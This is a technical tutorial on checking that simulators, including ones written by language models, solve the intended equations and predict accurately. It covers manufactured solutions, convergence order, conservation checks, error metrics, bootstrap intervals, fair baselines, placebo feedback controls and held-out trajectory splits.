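Suppose the reviewer chooses T = 20 + t², with t in minutes. The left side of the equation is then 2t and the cooling term is −0.05t², so the equation holds if S(t) = 2t + 0.05t². The formula doesn't have to describe real coffee, because the test only needs a known answer. The reviewer adds S(t) × Δt to the temperature at each step, starts the program at 20 °C and runs it for ten simulated minutes. The correct final temperature is 120 °C.

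| Time step | Program with Newton's law | Program with constant cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 112.0 °C | 93.3 °C |
| 0.5 minutes | 116.0 °C | 99.4 °C |
| 0.25 minutes | 118.0 °C | 102.5 °C |
| Limit for very small steps | 120.0 °C | 105.7 °C |

Halving the time step halves the error of the program that uses Newton's law. The other program approaches the wrong temperature, so the test reveals a fault that would not have shown up in five minutes of thermometer readings.

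The reviewer has to derive S(t) from the intended equation, because deriving it from the code would let any equation pass. The chosen answer must also make every term matter. If the temperature chosen for the steel rod never changed, the time derivative would be zero, and a program without that term would pass.

### Observed order of accuracy

If halving the time step halves a method's error, the method is first-order. If the error falls to a quarter, the method is second-order. A reviewer can measure the order p without knowing the exact answer by running the program with three step sizes, 4h, 2h and h:

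p = log₂((f_4h − f_2h) / (f_2h − f_h))

Here f is any single result of the simulation. For the original coffee simulator, starting at 90 °C, let f be the temperature after ten minutes. Steps of 2, 1 and 0.5 minutes give 61.3343, 61.9116 and 62.1881 °C, so

p = log₂(−0.5773 / −0.2765) = 1.06

This is close to 1, the value expected for the program's first-order method. If the documentation had described a second-order method, the same result would suggest a coding mistake. The formula works the same way for the cell size of a mesh.

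The steps have to be small enough for the error to follow this pattern. With steps of 40, 20 and 10 minutes, the coffee simulator gives −50, 20 and 24.4 °C after 40 minutes, and the formula returns p = 4 even though the method is first-order. Repeating the test with smaller steps would give a different p.

A good value of p also doesn't show that the code solves the intended equation. A simulator with k = 0.5 instead of 0.05 would pass the order test if its steps were small enough. The program with constant cooling gives 59 °C at every step size, so the formula for p becomes 0/0. Combining the order test with a manufactured solution solves this problem, because the results must then approach a known answer at the expected rate.

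Some equations have a known exact solution, so the reviewer doesn't need to manufacture one. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, tested GEOS, a simulator of underground fluids and rock, on the settling of a wet, porous layer under a load. Smaller cells and time steps reduced the error. With 80 cells, the largest errors were 0.33% for pressure and 1.07% for displacement. They prepared this test without a language model, so it checks the simulator and its settings but not generated code.

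### Conservation balances and limiting cases

Some quantities must add up regardless of the details of a simulation. In an epidemic model without births, deaths or travel, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people must always sum to the same total. In a sealed underground reservoir, the increase in stored carbon dioxide must equal the amount injected. Checking these totals takes little computation and requires no reference data.

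A mass balance check can pass even when the code simulates the wrong scenario. Taverniers and colleagues asked for an injection of 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring until day 3,650. Some of the generated input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop the injection on time. The mass balance check still passed because the simulated reservoir stored everything the well injected. Comparing the rate and dates in the input file with the request reveals this mistake.

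Limiting cases are extreme settings with an obvious answer. Coffee that starts at room temperature should stay there, but the program with constant cooling makes it colder than the room. A steel rod's temperature should hardly change in the first moment, but the simulation without a time derivative reaches its final temperatures immediately. A surface with no convective cooling should lose no heat to its surroundings. The file that fixes the surface at 20 K has no cooling coefficient for a reviewer to set to zero, which is a sign of the fault.

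### The Judge Agent

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, automates several of these checks. A language model turns a request into a specification with six parts: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting conditions, the desired outputs and the permitted error. The Judge Agent then applies five checks before any code runs:

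- The units must be consistent.
- The boundary and starting conditions must be compatible.
- The problem must be well-posed, meaning that it has exactly one solution and that small changes in the data cause only small changes in it. The numerical method must also be stable.
- The specification must classify the problem correctly.
- The required accuracy must be affordable.

If a check fails, the system can redesign the simulation up to three times or reject the request. Once the checks pass, another agent writes and runs the solver, and the Judge examines the result for violations of conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits. It also substitutes the solution into the equations to measure how much the two sides differ.

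Yang tested the system on 134 problems. Without the Judge, it gave a wrong answer with no warning in 56 of them (42%). The checks before the run caught 48 of these failures, and the examination afterwards caught another 6, leaving 2 (1.5% of all the problems). Both occurred at points where a solution can branch, such as when a column may buckle to either side.

The 134 problems include 12 that Yang used to design the checks and 50 that he wrote to break them, so the results on the other 72 are more informative. Twelve outside scientists submitted these from their own research, and an independent coordinator collected them before the system ran any. The system solved 64 (89%) with the Judge and 38 (53%) without it. On the 24 hardest, it solved 79% with the Judge and 29% without it.

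Yang founded the company that develops the system and is the paper's only author. The paper also contradicts itself in places. Its supplement lists three failures that the final examination missed, which would make the remaining rate 2.2%, and names a different language model than the main text does.

The system also reports an upper limit on the numerical error, but this limit assumes that the specification is correct. Given 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests, the language model wrote the wrong equations for four. The paper reports in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught 75%. A wrong specification can be internally consistent. For example, the steady equation for the steel rod has correct units and one stable solution. A reviewer therefore still has to compare the specification with the request.

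### Checking assumptions about chance

A random simulator also needs to draw from the right distribution. Suppose an epidemic program draws the number of new cases each day from a Poisson distribution with an average of 100, which has a standard deviation of 10. If the real counts have a standard deviation of 30, the program can get the average right and still make large outbreaks look almost impossible.

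Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, studied faults like this in probabilistic programs, which describe how chance produces a set of data and then estimate the unknown parameters. Most of these programs are statistical models, not simulators of a physical system, so the error rates may not carry over. Their checker combines four tests:

- **Posterior predictive checks** generate many artificial data sets from the fitted program. The checker raises an alarm if the real data have a mean, spread, maximum or number of zeros that falls in the most extreme 1% at either end.
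- **Simulation-based calibration** draws parameters from the program's own assumptions, generates data with them and tests whether the program recovers the parameters with the right degree of uncertainty.
- **Sampler diagnostics** show whether the algorithm that estimates the parameters has explored the possible values properly.
- **Held-out predictive density** measures how probable the program considers data that it was not fitted to.

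Xu and colleagues wrote 20 faulty programs, all of which ran, with 14 types of mistake among them. They gave each program ten data sets, for 200 cases. The share of faults that the checker caught depended on what it had to compare against.

| Method | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% |
| Checker without a reference program | 62% |
| Checker with a simple statistical model for comparison | 68% |
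| Checker with an automatic search through standard models | 78% |
| Checker with the correct program for comparison | 88% |

The checker also raised a false alarm on 2% of the correct programs. A reviewer will rarely have the correct program, so 62–78% is the realistic range. The unit tests could not catch any of the faults because they checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format. More surprisingly, simulation-based calibration caught only 5% of the faults when used alone, and its false alarm rate was also 5%. It tests a program against data generated from that program's own assumptions, so a consistent but wrong model passes.

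Xu and colleagues also had nine language models write programs from neutral descriptions. Among the programs that ran, the share with the wrong statistical assumptions ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The seven more capable models then tried to repair 98 of the faulty programs. They succeeded in 84% of cases with feedback from the checker, 71% with a review by another language model and 46% with no feedback. When told that all unit tests had passed, they succeeded in only 36%, presumably because the message suggested that nothing was wrong.

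### Why trajectories are still necessary

A simulation can pass its physical checks and still give inaccurate trajectories. Taverniers and colleagues made the first time step of a GEOS simulation 1,000 times longer and switched off a setting that stabilizes the solver. The run finished and passed every physical check, but its results differed from the original trajectory by up to 8.57%, above their 1% limit.

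In another test, the rock layer that seals a reservoir was given the permeability of the storage layer below it. This simulation also finished and passed its checks, because the error had not yet changed any checked output enough to raise an alarm. Comparing each layer's permeability with the request would have revealed the error immediately.

The coffee simulator shows how the checks complement one another. In this table, comparing equations means comparing their terms but not their coefficients.

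| Fault | Comparing equations | Reducing the time step | Comparing trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooling, with readings for five minutes | Finds it | Misses it | Almost misses it |
| Ten-minute step, with k fitted to compensate | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it at ten-minute readings |
| k typed as 0.5 instead of 0.05 | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| No evaporation in the intended equation or the code | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the coffee is hot enough |

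In the second row, the predicted temperature after ten minutes rises from 62.5 °C to 67.2 °C as the time step shrinks, so the fitted k works only at the original time step.

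## Measuring trajectory error and the size of the reduction

A coffee simulator can run reliably and solve the intended equation but still predict the wrong temperatures. Several formulas measure this error, and the choice of formula can determine whether a revision counts as an improvement. Suppose the baseline is off by 1, 1, 1 and 5 °C at four thermometer readings, and the revised version is off by 2 °C at all four.

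The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors e₁ to eₙ, ignoring their signs:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

It is 2 °C for both versions, so by this measure the revision achieved nothing. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging them, which gives large errors more weight:

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

RMSE falls from 2.65 °C to 2 °C, a reduction of 24%. RMSE makes sense when one large error does more harm than several small ones, for example when a grid simulator misses a voltage spike that destroys equipment. In other cases, MAE is easier to interpret. Authors should choose between the two before they see the results.

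### Normalised error

Many simulators predict quantities in different units, and the average of an error in degrees and an error in metres is not meaningful. A normalised error divides each error by a typical size for that quantity before averaging. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, by Singh (2026), examines a neural network that predicts 45 numbers describing a walking robot, and divides each error by that number's standard deviation in the recorded data. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) divides the MAE of each pump, tank or pipe by the range of its reference values, and counts the component as correct if the result is at most 5%. In that benchmark, trajectory accuracy did not correlate strongly with whether the generated code ran or how closely it resembled the reference code.

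Dividing by the range can make the same error look small or large. An MAE of 2 °C is 2.9% of the range for coffee that cools from 90 to 20 °C, which would pass the 5% threshold, but 20% for coffee that cools from 30 to 20 °C. If a reference value never changes, the formula divides by zero. The range should come from the reference trajectory, because otherwise predicting larger swings could lower a simulator's normalised error.

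Comparing a model's error with that of a very simple forecast helps to show whether the error is small enough to be useful. Singh compared two ways of training the robot network. After two seconds of simulated walking, the error in the robot's predicted position was 0.51 metres with the better method and 0.84 metres with the worse one, a reduction of 39%. But assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error than either, 0.45 metres.

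### One step or the whole run

A reviewer measures one-step error by restarting the simulator from the recorded state before every prediction, and full-run error by starting it once and letting it continue from its own predictions. The two errors can differ greatly. The coffee program that loses 3.1 °C every minute is never wrong by more than 3 °C during the first hour if it restarts each minute from the correct temperature, but it is wrong by about 120 °C at the end of that hour if it runs freely.

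The two measures can even rank simulators in opposite orders. Singh compared two training methods. Teacher forcing always gives the network the true previous state, while the other method makes the network continue from its own predictions for eight steps. Singh tested both on 20 stretches of recorded motion that the networks had not seen.

| Steps ahead | Simulated time | Error with teacher forcing, as a multiple of the other method's |
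|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.48 s | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2 s | 2.0 |
| 368 | 7.4 s | 5.0 |

Teacher forcing gives an error 10% lower than the alternative at one step, but five times as high over the full run. A network trained this way never gets its own errors as input during training, and Singh found that it amplifies them. These simulators are neural networks, not code written by a language model, but any simulator that continues from its own output can have the same problem.

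The length of the test should therefore match the intended use, though even that may not be enough. Singh also trained walking controllers inside 18 modified copies of the robot network. All 18 copies predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original at one and eight steps, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed.

### Comparing distributions for random simulators

Suppose an infection dies out in half of all epidemics and reaches 1,000 people in the other half. Simulator A reproduces these odds, while simulator B always predicts 500 cases. If a reviewer compares single runs with single reference epidemics, A is right half the time and off by 1,000 the other half, so its RMSE is 707. B is always off by 500, so its RMSE is 500, and the reviewer would prefer it even though no epidemic ever has 500 cases.

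The Wasserstein distance is 0 for A and 500 for B, which ranks them correctly because it compares the whole set of outcomes. In G-Sim, Holt and colleagues run the generated simulator and the reference simulator many times from the same state, measure the distance between the two sets of next states, and average over all the starting states in the test set. With a limited number of runs, even a perfect simulator will have a distance above zero. A reviewer can measure how far above zero by comparing two batches of runs from the reference simulator.

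A real epidemic happens only once, so there is no set of outcomes to compare with. A reviewer can instead count how often the observed values fall within the simulator's predicted range. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, about 68% of the observations should lie within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. For the published version of the robot network, Singh found that only 4.6% did at 100 steps, so its predicted ranges were far too narrow.

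### Chaotic systems and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error grows exponentially. If the error at the start is δ₀ and the growth rate is λ, the error after a time t is about δ₀ × e^(λt). Setting this equal to the largest acceptable error, Δ, gives the prediction horizon, which is how long the forecast remains useful:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose errors in a weather simulator double every two days, so λ is 0.35 per day. If the starting temperature is wrong by 0.1 °C and the user can accept an error of 3 °C, the horizon is (1/0.35) × ln(30), or about 10 days. Measuring the starting temperature ten times more accurately extends the horizon only to about 16 days. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* notes that the horizon depends only weakly on the starting error and the tolerance, so λ is the main influence.

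The formula is a rough guide. *Predictability* points out that λ is an average, while the actual growth rate varies over time, and that λ strictly describes only infinitesimally small errors. The formula also assumes that the simulator is perfect. Mistakes in its equations add new errors at every step and shorten the horizon. To estimate λ, a reviewer can run the simulator twice from almost identical states and measure how fast the two runs separate. In the coffee simulator, the runs converge because both cool towards room temperature, so small initial errors do not limit the horizon.

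Before the horizon, MAE and RMSE work as usual. A month into the weather simulation, even a simulator with perfect equations would predict the wrong temperature for a given day, so a smaller error on that day is mostly luck. A good simulator should still get the climate right, including how often each temperature occurs and how quickly the weather changes.

A common test uses the power spectrum, which shows how much of a variable's movement occurs at each frequency. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) scales each spectrum so that its values sum to one, and calculates the Hellinger distance between the model's spectrum q and the reference spectrum p:

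D = √(½ × Σ (√q − √p)²)

The sum runs over all frequencies. D is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra that do not overlap. If the reference's movement is split equally between two frequencies and the simulator's is all at one of them, D is 0.54. The Wasserstein distance can also compare spectra, but *Position* (2026) notes that it has no upper limit, which makes it harder to interpret.

A simulator can have the right spectrum and still move between states incorrectly, so *Physics is the Best Teacher* also divides the possible states into two regions and compares how the model and the reference switch between them. These tests need long runs. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses 10,000 steps and reports short-term error separately.

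Reporting both pointwise error and long-run measures matters because they can disagree. *PathFM* (2026) tested several forecasting networks on 135 chaotic systems. Chronos-1 had larger pointwise errors than Chronos-2 but came closer to the correct spectrum and distribution of states. It did worse than Chronos-2 on two other long-run measures. Someone who chose a single measure after seeing these results could make either network look better.

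### Comparing sequences of events

When a program produces a list of events, such as patients arriving and leaving, a reviewer has to compare the order of the events as well as their values. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for code that controls an X-ray instrument. It runs a reference program and the language model's program on a simulated instrument and records the name, new value and time of every change. An alignment algorithm then pairs the matching events and finds the missing, extra and altered ones.

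For tasks without heating, the score is

score = 0.8 × share of matching events + 0.2 × timing score

The timing score measures whether the matched events happened at the right pace. For tasks with heating, the weight on matching events drops to 0.6, and a comparison of the two temperature curves has a weight of 0.2.

In one task, a model had to move a sample and then align it. The open-source model Qwen2.5-Coder moved the sample correctly but called an alignment function that did not exist. Half the events matched and the timing of those events was perfect, so the program scored 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The failed alignment did not lower the timing score, because that score covers only matched events.

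The method can also penalise correct code. Another task asked for measurements at every point of a grid. Code from OpenAI's GPT-5 followed a zigzag path, which reduces motor movement, and scored 0.65 because the order differed from the reference. Athene-v2's code confused absolute and relative positions, so it measured at the wrong points, yet it still scored 0.53. A reviewer looking only at the scores would see little difference between the valid program and the broken one. In a hospital simulator, the order in which two patients arrive on the same day may be equally unimportant, so the reviewer should decide beforehand which changes of order count as errors.

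### Measurement noise sets a floor

Thermometer readings also contain errors. If their random errors have a standard deviation σ of 0.5 °C, even a perfect simulator will have an RMSE of about 0.5 °C and, for normally distributed noise, an MAE of about 0.4 °C. An RMSE well below 0.5 °C on many readings suggests that the authors fitted the simulator to the noise.

Noise can also hide a real improvement. If the thermometer's errors are independent of the simulator's, the two combine as follows:

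measured RMSE² = true RMSE² + σ²

Suppose a revision lowers the simulator's true RMSE by 67%, from 0.6 to 0.2 °C. The measured RMSE falls by only 31%, from 0.78 to 0.54 °C.

A reviewer can estimate σ by putting two thermometers of the same type in one cup and dividing the standard deviation of the difference between their readings by √2. This method misses any error the thermometers share. If both read 1 °C too high, the predictions of a simulator calibrated to either one will also be 1 °C too high, but its measured error will still look small.

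### Scoring choices that lower the error

Shifting the simulated trajectory in time before comparing it with the reference can lower the reported error without any change to the simulator. This is reasonable if two clocks were not synchronised, and *Vid2Sid* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows shifts of up to one second between videos of real and simulated robots. But a shift can also remove a real error. If a coffee simulator starts 3.6 °C too hot, it follows the correct cooling curve one minute late, and a one-minute shift removes the error completely. Authors should use the same rule for shifting both versions of the simulator and also report the errors without a shift.

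The inputs also need the correct timing. Singh found that the published test code for the robot network fed in each motor command one step late, which raised the one-step error by 55%. Fixing the timing after the baseline measurement but before the revised one would lower the measured error by 35% with no change to the network.

Leaving out the beginning of a run can hide nearly all of the important error. If a coffee simulator uses k = 0.10 and the correct value is 0.05, it predicts a temperature 17.5 °C too low after about 14 minutes. After 90 minutes, both the real and the simulated coffee are close to room temperature, so the difference is less than 0.8 °C. Discarding the start is appropriate for comparing the long-run behaviour of a chaotic system, but not for predicting when coffee will be cool enough to drink.

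Easier inputs have a similar effect. Starting the same simulator at 25 °C instead of 90 °C makes every error 14 times smaller, a 93% reduction. In Vid2Sid, a language model can choose how far the robot moves, so Qiu and colleagues set a minimum to stop the model from lowering the error by keeping the robot almost still.

### Replaying until the simulation succeeds

Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, repeated simulations from slightly different starting positions. They recorded 3,525 trajectories of a robot performing seven tasks, such as placing a cup on a plate, under a person's remote control, and replayed the joint movements in a simulator. They took each object's starting position from a camera image, and a small error in this position could make the simulated hand miss the cup.

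When a replay failed, the program moved the object by up to 1 cm along each direction of the table, turned it by any angle and tried again. It made up to eight attempts and stopped at the first success. This procedure succeeded for 97.8% of the trajectories.

That figure is the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, which can be much higher than the chance of success in a single attempt. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the overall rate would be

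1 − (1 − p)⁸

With p = 0.38, this is 97.8%, so a simulator that failed on most attempts could produce the same result. The true single-attempt rate may be much higher, since many replays may have worked the first time.

Wang and colleagues used the search to collect training data, which was sensible because they needed only one successful replay of each trajectory. They tested the simulator's realism separately by training six robot controllers on real data and six counterparts on simulated data. Success rates in the real world and in simulation differed by 2.1 percentage points on average. The replay rate would be a misleading measure of improvement. Giving the baseline one attempt and the revised version eight could raise the success rate from 38% to 97.8% even if the code were identical. Both versions should get the same number of attempts, and the report should include the success rate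 on the first attempt.

### From errors to a percentage

Suppose an evaluation includes four cups of coffee, and the revision changes the average error for each cup as follows.

| Cup | Baseline error | Revised error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 °C | 4 °C | 60% |
| 2 | 2 °C | 2.2 °C | −10% |
| 3 | 2 °C | 2.2 °C | −10% |
| 4 | 2 °C | 2.2 °C | −10% |
| Mean | 4 °C | 2.65 °C | |

The size of the reduction has several correct values, depending on how it is calculated. The mean error falls by 34%, but the average of the four cups' reductions is only 7.5%, and the simulator became less accurate for three of the four. If each error stays constant throughout its trajectory, the RMSE over all readings falls by 48%.

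The 34% is useful if the total error matters, for instance because every degree costs money, but it is a poor guide to a typical cup. The 7.5% gives every cup equal weight, but percentages are unstable when the baseline error is small. If a fifth cup went from 0.1 to 0.3 °C, its reduction would be −200% and the average would fall to −34%, although a change of 0.2 °C hardly matters. A report with few trajectories should list both errors for each one. A report with many should give both mean errors, the percentage and the share of trajectories that got worse.

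### Intervals that keep the trajectories together

Four cups may not be enough to show that the revision would help with a fifth. To estimate the uncertainty, a reviewer can use a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw four cups at random from the table, allowing the same cup to appear more than once.
2. Keep each cup's baseline error together with its revised error.
3. Calculate the reduction in the mean error for these four draws.
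4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In this example, cup 1 is missing from 32% of the draws, and in those draws the error rises by 10%. When cup 1 appears three times, the error falls by 56%. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from −10% to 56%, so the data do not establish an improvement. The interval is also rough because there are so few cups.

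Pairing the two errors for each trajectory matters because some trajectories are difficult for every simulator. Suppose three cups have baseline errors of 1, 5 and 9 °C and revised errors of 0.8, 4.5 and 8.2 °C. Separate intervals for the two versions would overlap almost completely, but pairing the errors shows that the revised version did better on every cup.

Reviewers should sample whole trajectories rather than single readings. If the simulated temperature is too high at minute 10, it will probably be too high at minute 11, so 60 readings from one cup contain much less information than one reading from each of 60 cups. Singh reported an advantage for one training method at eight steps, based partly on overlapping stretches of the same recordings, and withdrew the claim when results from separate stretches were inconclusive. Even if all four of four trajectories improved, the evidence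 would be weak. If each trajectory were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

### Giving the baseline the same effort

Calibration accounted for most of the error reduction in G-Sim's epidemic task, so a fair baseline must be tuned with the same training trajectories, search method and number of simulator runs as the revised version. If the revision adds parameters, the same number of runs may be too few for the larger model, so researchers can also continue tuning both versions until their errors stop falling.

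In G-Sim's hospital task, the first program had an error of 102 without calibration and 103 after calibration by evolutionary search. The full loop with this search reached 101, so revising the structure had almost no effect. When Holt and colleagues calibrated with simulation-based inference instead, the full loop reached 5.24. These results do not show that the revisions caused the 95% reduction, because the calibrated baseline used evolutionary search. The main results do not include the right baseline, which is the first program calibrated with simulation-based inference.

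Weak baselines were common before language models wrote simulators. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved fluid equations better than standard methods. Of these, 60 (79%) used an unfairly weak baseline. Some compared a fast, inaccurate neural network with a slow, highly accurate solver that could have run faster at the network's accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven.

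A language model's search also needs a fair comparison with simpler methods, because picking the best of many candidates lowers the error even if the feedback doesn't help. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a system that repeatedly revises programs, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20. The first method, which asked a language model for independent programs and kept the best one, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so some of these results may be due to chance.

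The prompts also have to be equal. ShinkaEvolve found the best known result for a circle-packing problem in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

### Separating feedback from extra search

Even with equal budgets, a revision loop differs from independent attempts because the model's prompt is longer and includes its earlier work and a rough indication of how well it is doing. To test whether the details of the feedback help, researchers can use a placebo control, as in medical trials. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) did this for software tests in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, and their design could also work for simulators.

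Their models had to write test inputs that expose faulty solutions to programming problems. The score was the percentage of faulty programs that the tests caught, using faults that had played no part in the feedback or selection. There were three conditions:

- **Plain:** the model answered the same prompt three times without feedback.
- **Real feedback:** after each round, the model saw which faults each of its earlier inputs had caught and which faults remained.
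- **Placebo feedback:** the prompt had the same form and the same amount of history, including the number of faults caught, but the program randomly changed which input had supposedly caught which fault.

All three conditions allowed the same number of candidate tests. Liang and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, on two sets of problems. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

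| Problems | Model | Placebo minus plain | Real minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | Qwen2.5 | −6.24 | +0.13 (−1.56 to 1.80) |
| 114 | Qwen3.5 | +3.23 | −0.50 (−2.13 to 1.08) |
| 138 | Qwen2.5 | −11.39 | +1.99 (0.08 to 3.88) |
| 138 | Qwen3.5 | +4.47 | +0.28 (−1.41 to 2.03) |

On the first set, real feedback raised Qwen3.5's score by 2.73 points over the plain condition, while false feedback, the placebo, raised it by 3.23 points. The improvement therefore probably came from the form of the loop or from knowing the number of faults caught. Without the placebo, the gain would have looked like evidence that the model learned from the feedback.

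For the 138 problems, Liang and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points was too small to matter. The whole interval had to lie above +2 to establish a useful benefit, or between −2 and +2 to establish that real and placebo feedback were equivalent. Neither model met either condition. The 1.99-point advantage for Qwen2.5 also disappeared when they compared equal numbers of usable tests.

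The experiment therefore leaves open whether accurate details help. Liang and colleagues designed the placebo for the first set after seeing the results of real feedback. For the second set, they lowered the required number of faulty programs per problem from 20 to 18 because too few problems qualified, but did so before running the models. Larger models may also make better use of detailed feedback.

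For the coffee simulator, a placebo could use real error reports but attach them to the wrong earlier programs. The conditions with no feedback, placebo feedback and real feedback would all need the same number of candidate programs, the same calibration and the same rule for choosing the winner. Suppose the baseline error is 2.0 °C and the final errors are 1.4 °C without feedback, 1.3 °C with the placebo and 1.2 °C with real feedback. The full loop reduced the error by 40%, but accurate feedback accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.8 °C. The condition without feedback is still necessary, because false reports could lead the model to write worse programs and make real feedback look better than it is.

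## Choosing held-out trajectories and keeping them out of the loop

Suppose an object slows down in water according to dv/dt = −0.1v², where v is its speed in metres per second, so doubling the speed quadruples the deceleration. A language model has written a simulator that uses dv/dt = −cv instead, with c = 0.3. For an object that starts at 2 m/s, the simulator predicts 0.45 m/s after five seconds, while the true speed is 1 m/s. Refitting c to this run gives 0.139 and cuts the error at five seconds from 0.55 m/s to zero.

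On this run, the error reduction is 100%. At other starting speeds, the same change can make the simulator much less accurate. If v₀ is the starting speed, the true speed after t seconds is v₀ / (1 + 0.1v₀t) and the simulated speed is v₀ × e^(−ct). These formulas give the following errors at five seconds.

| Starting speed | True speed after 5 s | Error with c = 0.3 | Error with c = 0.139 |
|---|---|---|---|
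| 2 m/s (used for the refit) | 1.00 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s | 1.11 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 1.43 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 1.07 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 1.67 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 3.33 m/s |

The refit makes the error almost six times as large for an object that starts at 10 m/s. The old value of c is better for every starting speed above about 3.5 m/s. The two drag laws agree only when c = 0.1v, so c = 0.139 is correct only at 1.39 m/s, a typical speed in the slowest run. Fitting c to the fastest run would give 0.358 and an error of 0.67 m/s on the slowest run. No value of c works for both runs because the simulation uses the wrong form of drag law.

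### Why time steps are not enough

With c = 0.139, the simulator's error stays within 0.09 m/s throughout the run that starts at 2 m/s, so it would do well on any readings a reviewer held out at random from that run. Such a test would show only whether the simulator can fill gaps in a run it already fits. To test whether it can predict a new run, the reviewer has to hold out every reading from a run.

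*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) acknowledges this limit in one of its tests, which split 20,000 rows at random into 16,000 for training and 4,000 for testing. Many programs also cut long recordings into short windows, and shuffling those windows before the split puts pieces of the same recording in both the training and test sets. *Tri-Info* (2026), a paper on predicting when robots will fail, avoids this by assigning whole trajectories to training or testing before cutting them into windows.

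Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, measured how much a leak of this kind lowers the apparent error. The experiment used neural networks that predict the flight of a 27-gram quadcopter, not code written by a language model. Shulman set aside 26 complete flights for testing and trained two versions of a network on 16,000 short samples each. The first version trained only on samples from other flights. For the second, a quarter of the samples came from the test flights. Shulman kept the other training conditions the same and repeated the comparison with 20 random seeds.

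One second into the simulated flight, the position error was 0.299 metres without the leak and 0.262 metres with it, so the leak made the network look 12% better. But the 95% interval for the difference just included zero, so the result was negative under the rule Shulman had fixed in advance. The leak lowered the error by 18% at half a second and by 10% at two seconds, and both of those intervals excluded zero. The leak was strong, since about 90% of the leaked samples came from the stretches of flight that the test covered.

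The effect may depend on how much a model can memorise. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, tested neural networks that predict a ship's position from the signals it broadcasts. A network with several million parameters had a 23–25% lower one-hour error when the same ships appeared in training and testing than when the ships were different. For a network with 0.43 million parameters, the difference was 2% or less. A drag simulator with a single parameter can memorise almost nothing, but a language model could still write a special case for one recording into its code.

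### Which claim each split supports

Held-out trajectories can differ from the feedback set in several ways, and a good result supports claims only about the kinds of difference tested.

| What is new in the held-out runs | Example | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Coffee that starts at 85 °C, after calibration at 80 and 90 °C | The simulator works from other starting points in the tested range |
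| Input | A robot receives a movement command that it did not receive during calibration | The simulator predicts the response to new commands |
| Operating regime | The object in water moves at 10 m/s instead of 2 m/s | The equations still hold where other effects may dominate |
| Time period | Calibration uses an epidemic's first two months, and the test uses the third | The simulator can forecast the same system |
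| Physical unit | The test uses another mug, robot or hospital | The simulator works for other units of the same kind |

The drag example shows why a new starting state is weaker evidence than a new regime. A held-out run starting at 2.5 m/s would confirm the refit, with a 75% error reduction. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends testing a calibrated robot simulator at speeds, loads and contact points outside the fitting data. Calibration can correct wrong parameters but not missing physics, and such tests help to tell the two apart.

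In one of the monograph's examples, a real robot fails to open a drawer that its simulated counterpart opens easily. The real drawer has a soft-close damper that is missing from the simulation. After the engineers add the damper to the simulation and fit its parameters, they test the robot on other drawers at the same site and elsewhere. Testing only the original drawer would not show whether the correction applies to any other.

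A change of regime can cause far larger errors than a change of unit. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had also trained the networks on one part of the US Gulf coast and tested them on another. The large network's one-hour error rose from 2.2 to 24.6 kilometres. That network represented positions by absolute longitude and latitude, and 99.9% of the test cases fell in longitude bands absent from training. The small network used distances relative to the ship, and its error rose only from 2.8 to 3.8 kilometres. A language model can introduce the same weakness into a simulator by hard-coding a location or date.

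In a split by time, the test period must come after the calibration period. If a reviewer held out random days of an epidemic, the simulator could come close to the cases on day 30 just by fitting days 29 and 31. Even with the periods in the right order, the test gives little evidence of how the simulator performs on new units. In the ship data from Danish waters, errors were 13% lower for familiar ships in a later period than for new ships, but on the Gulf coast they were only 2% lower.

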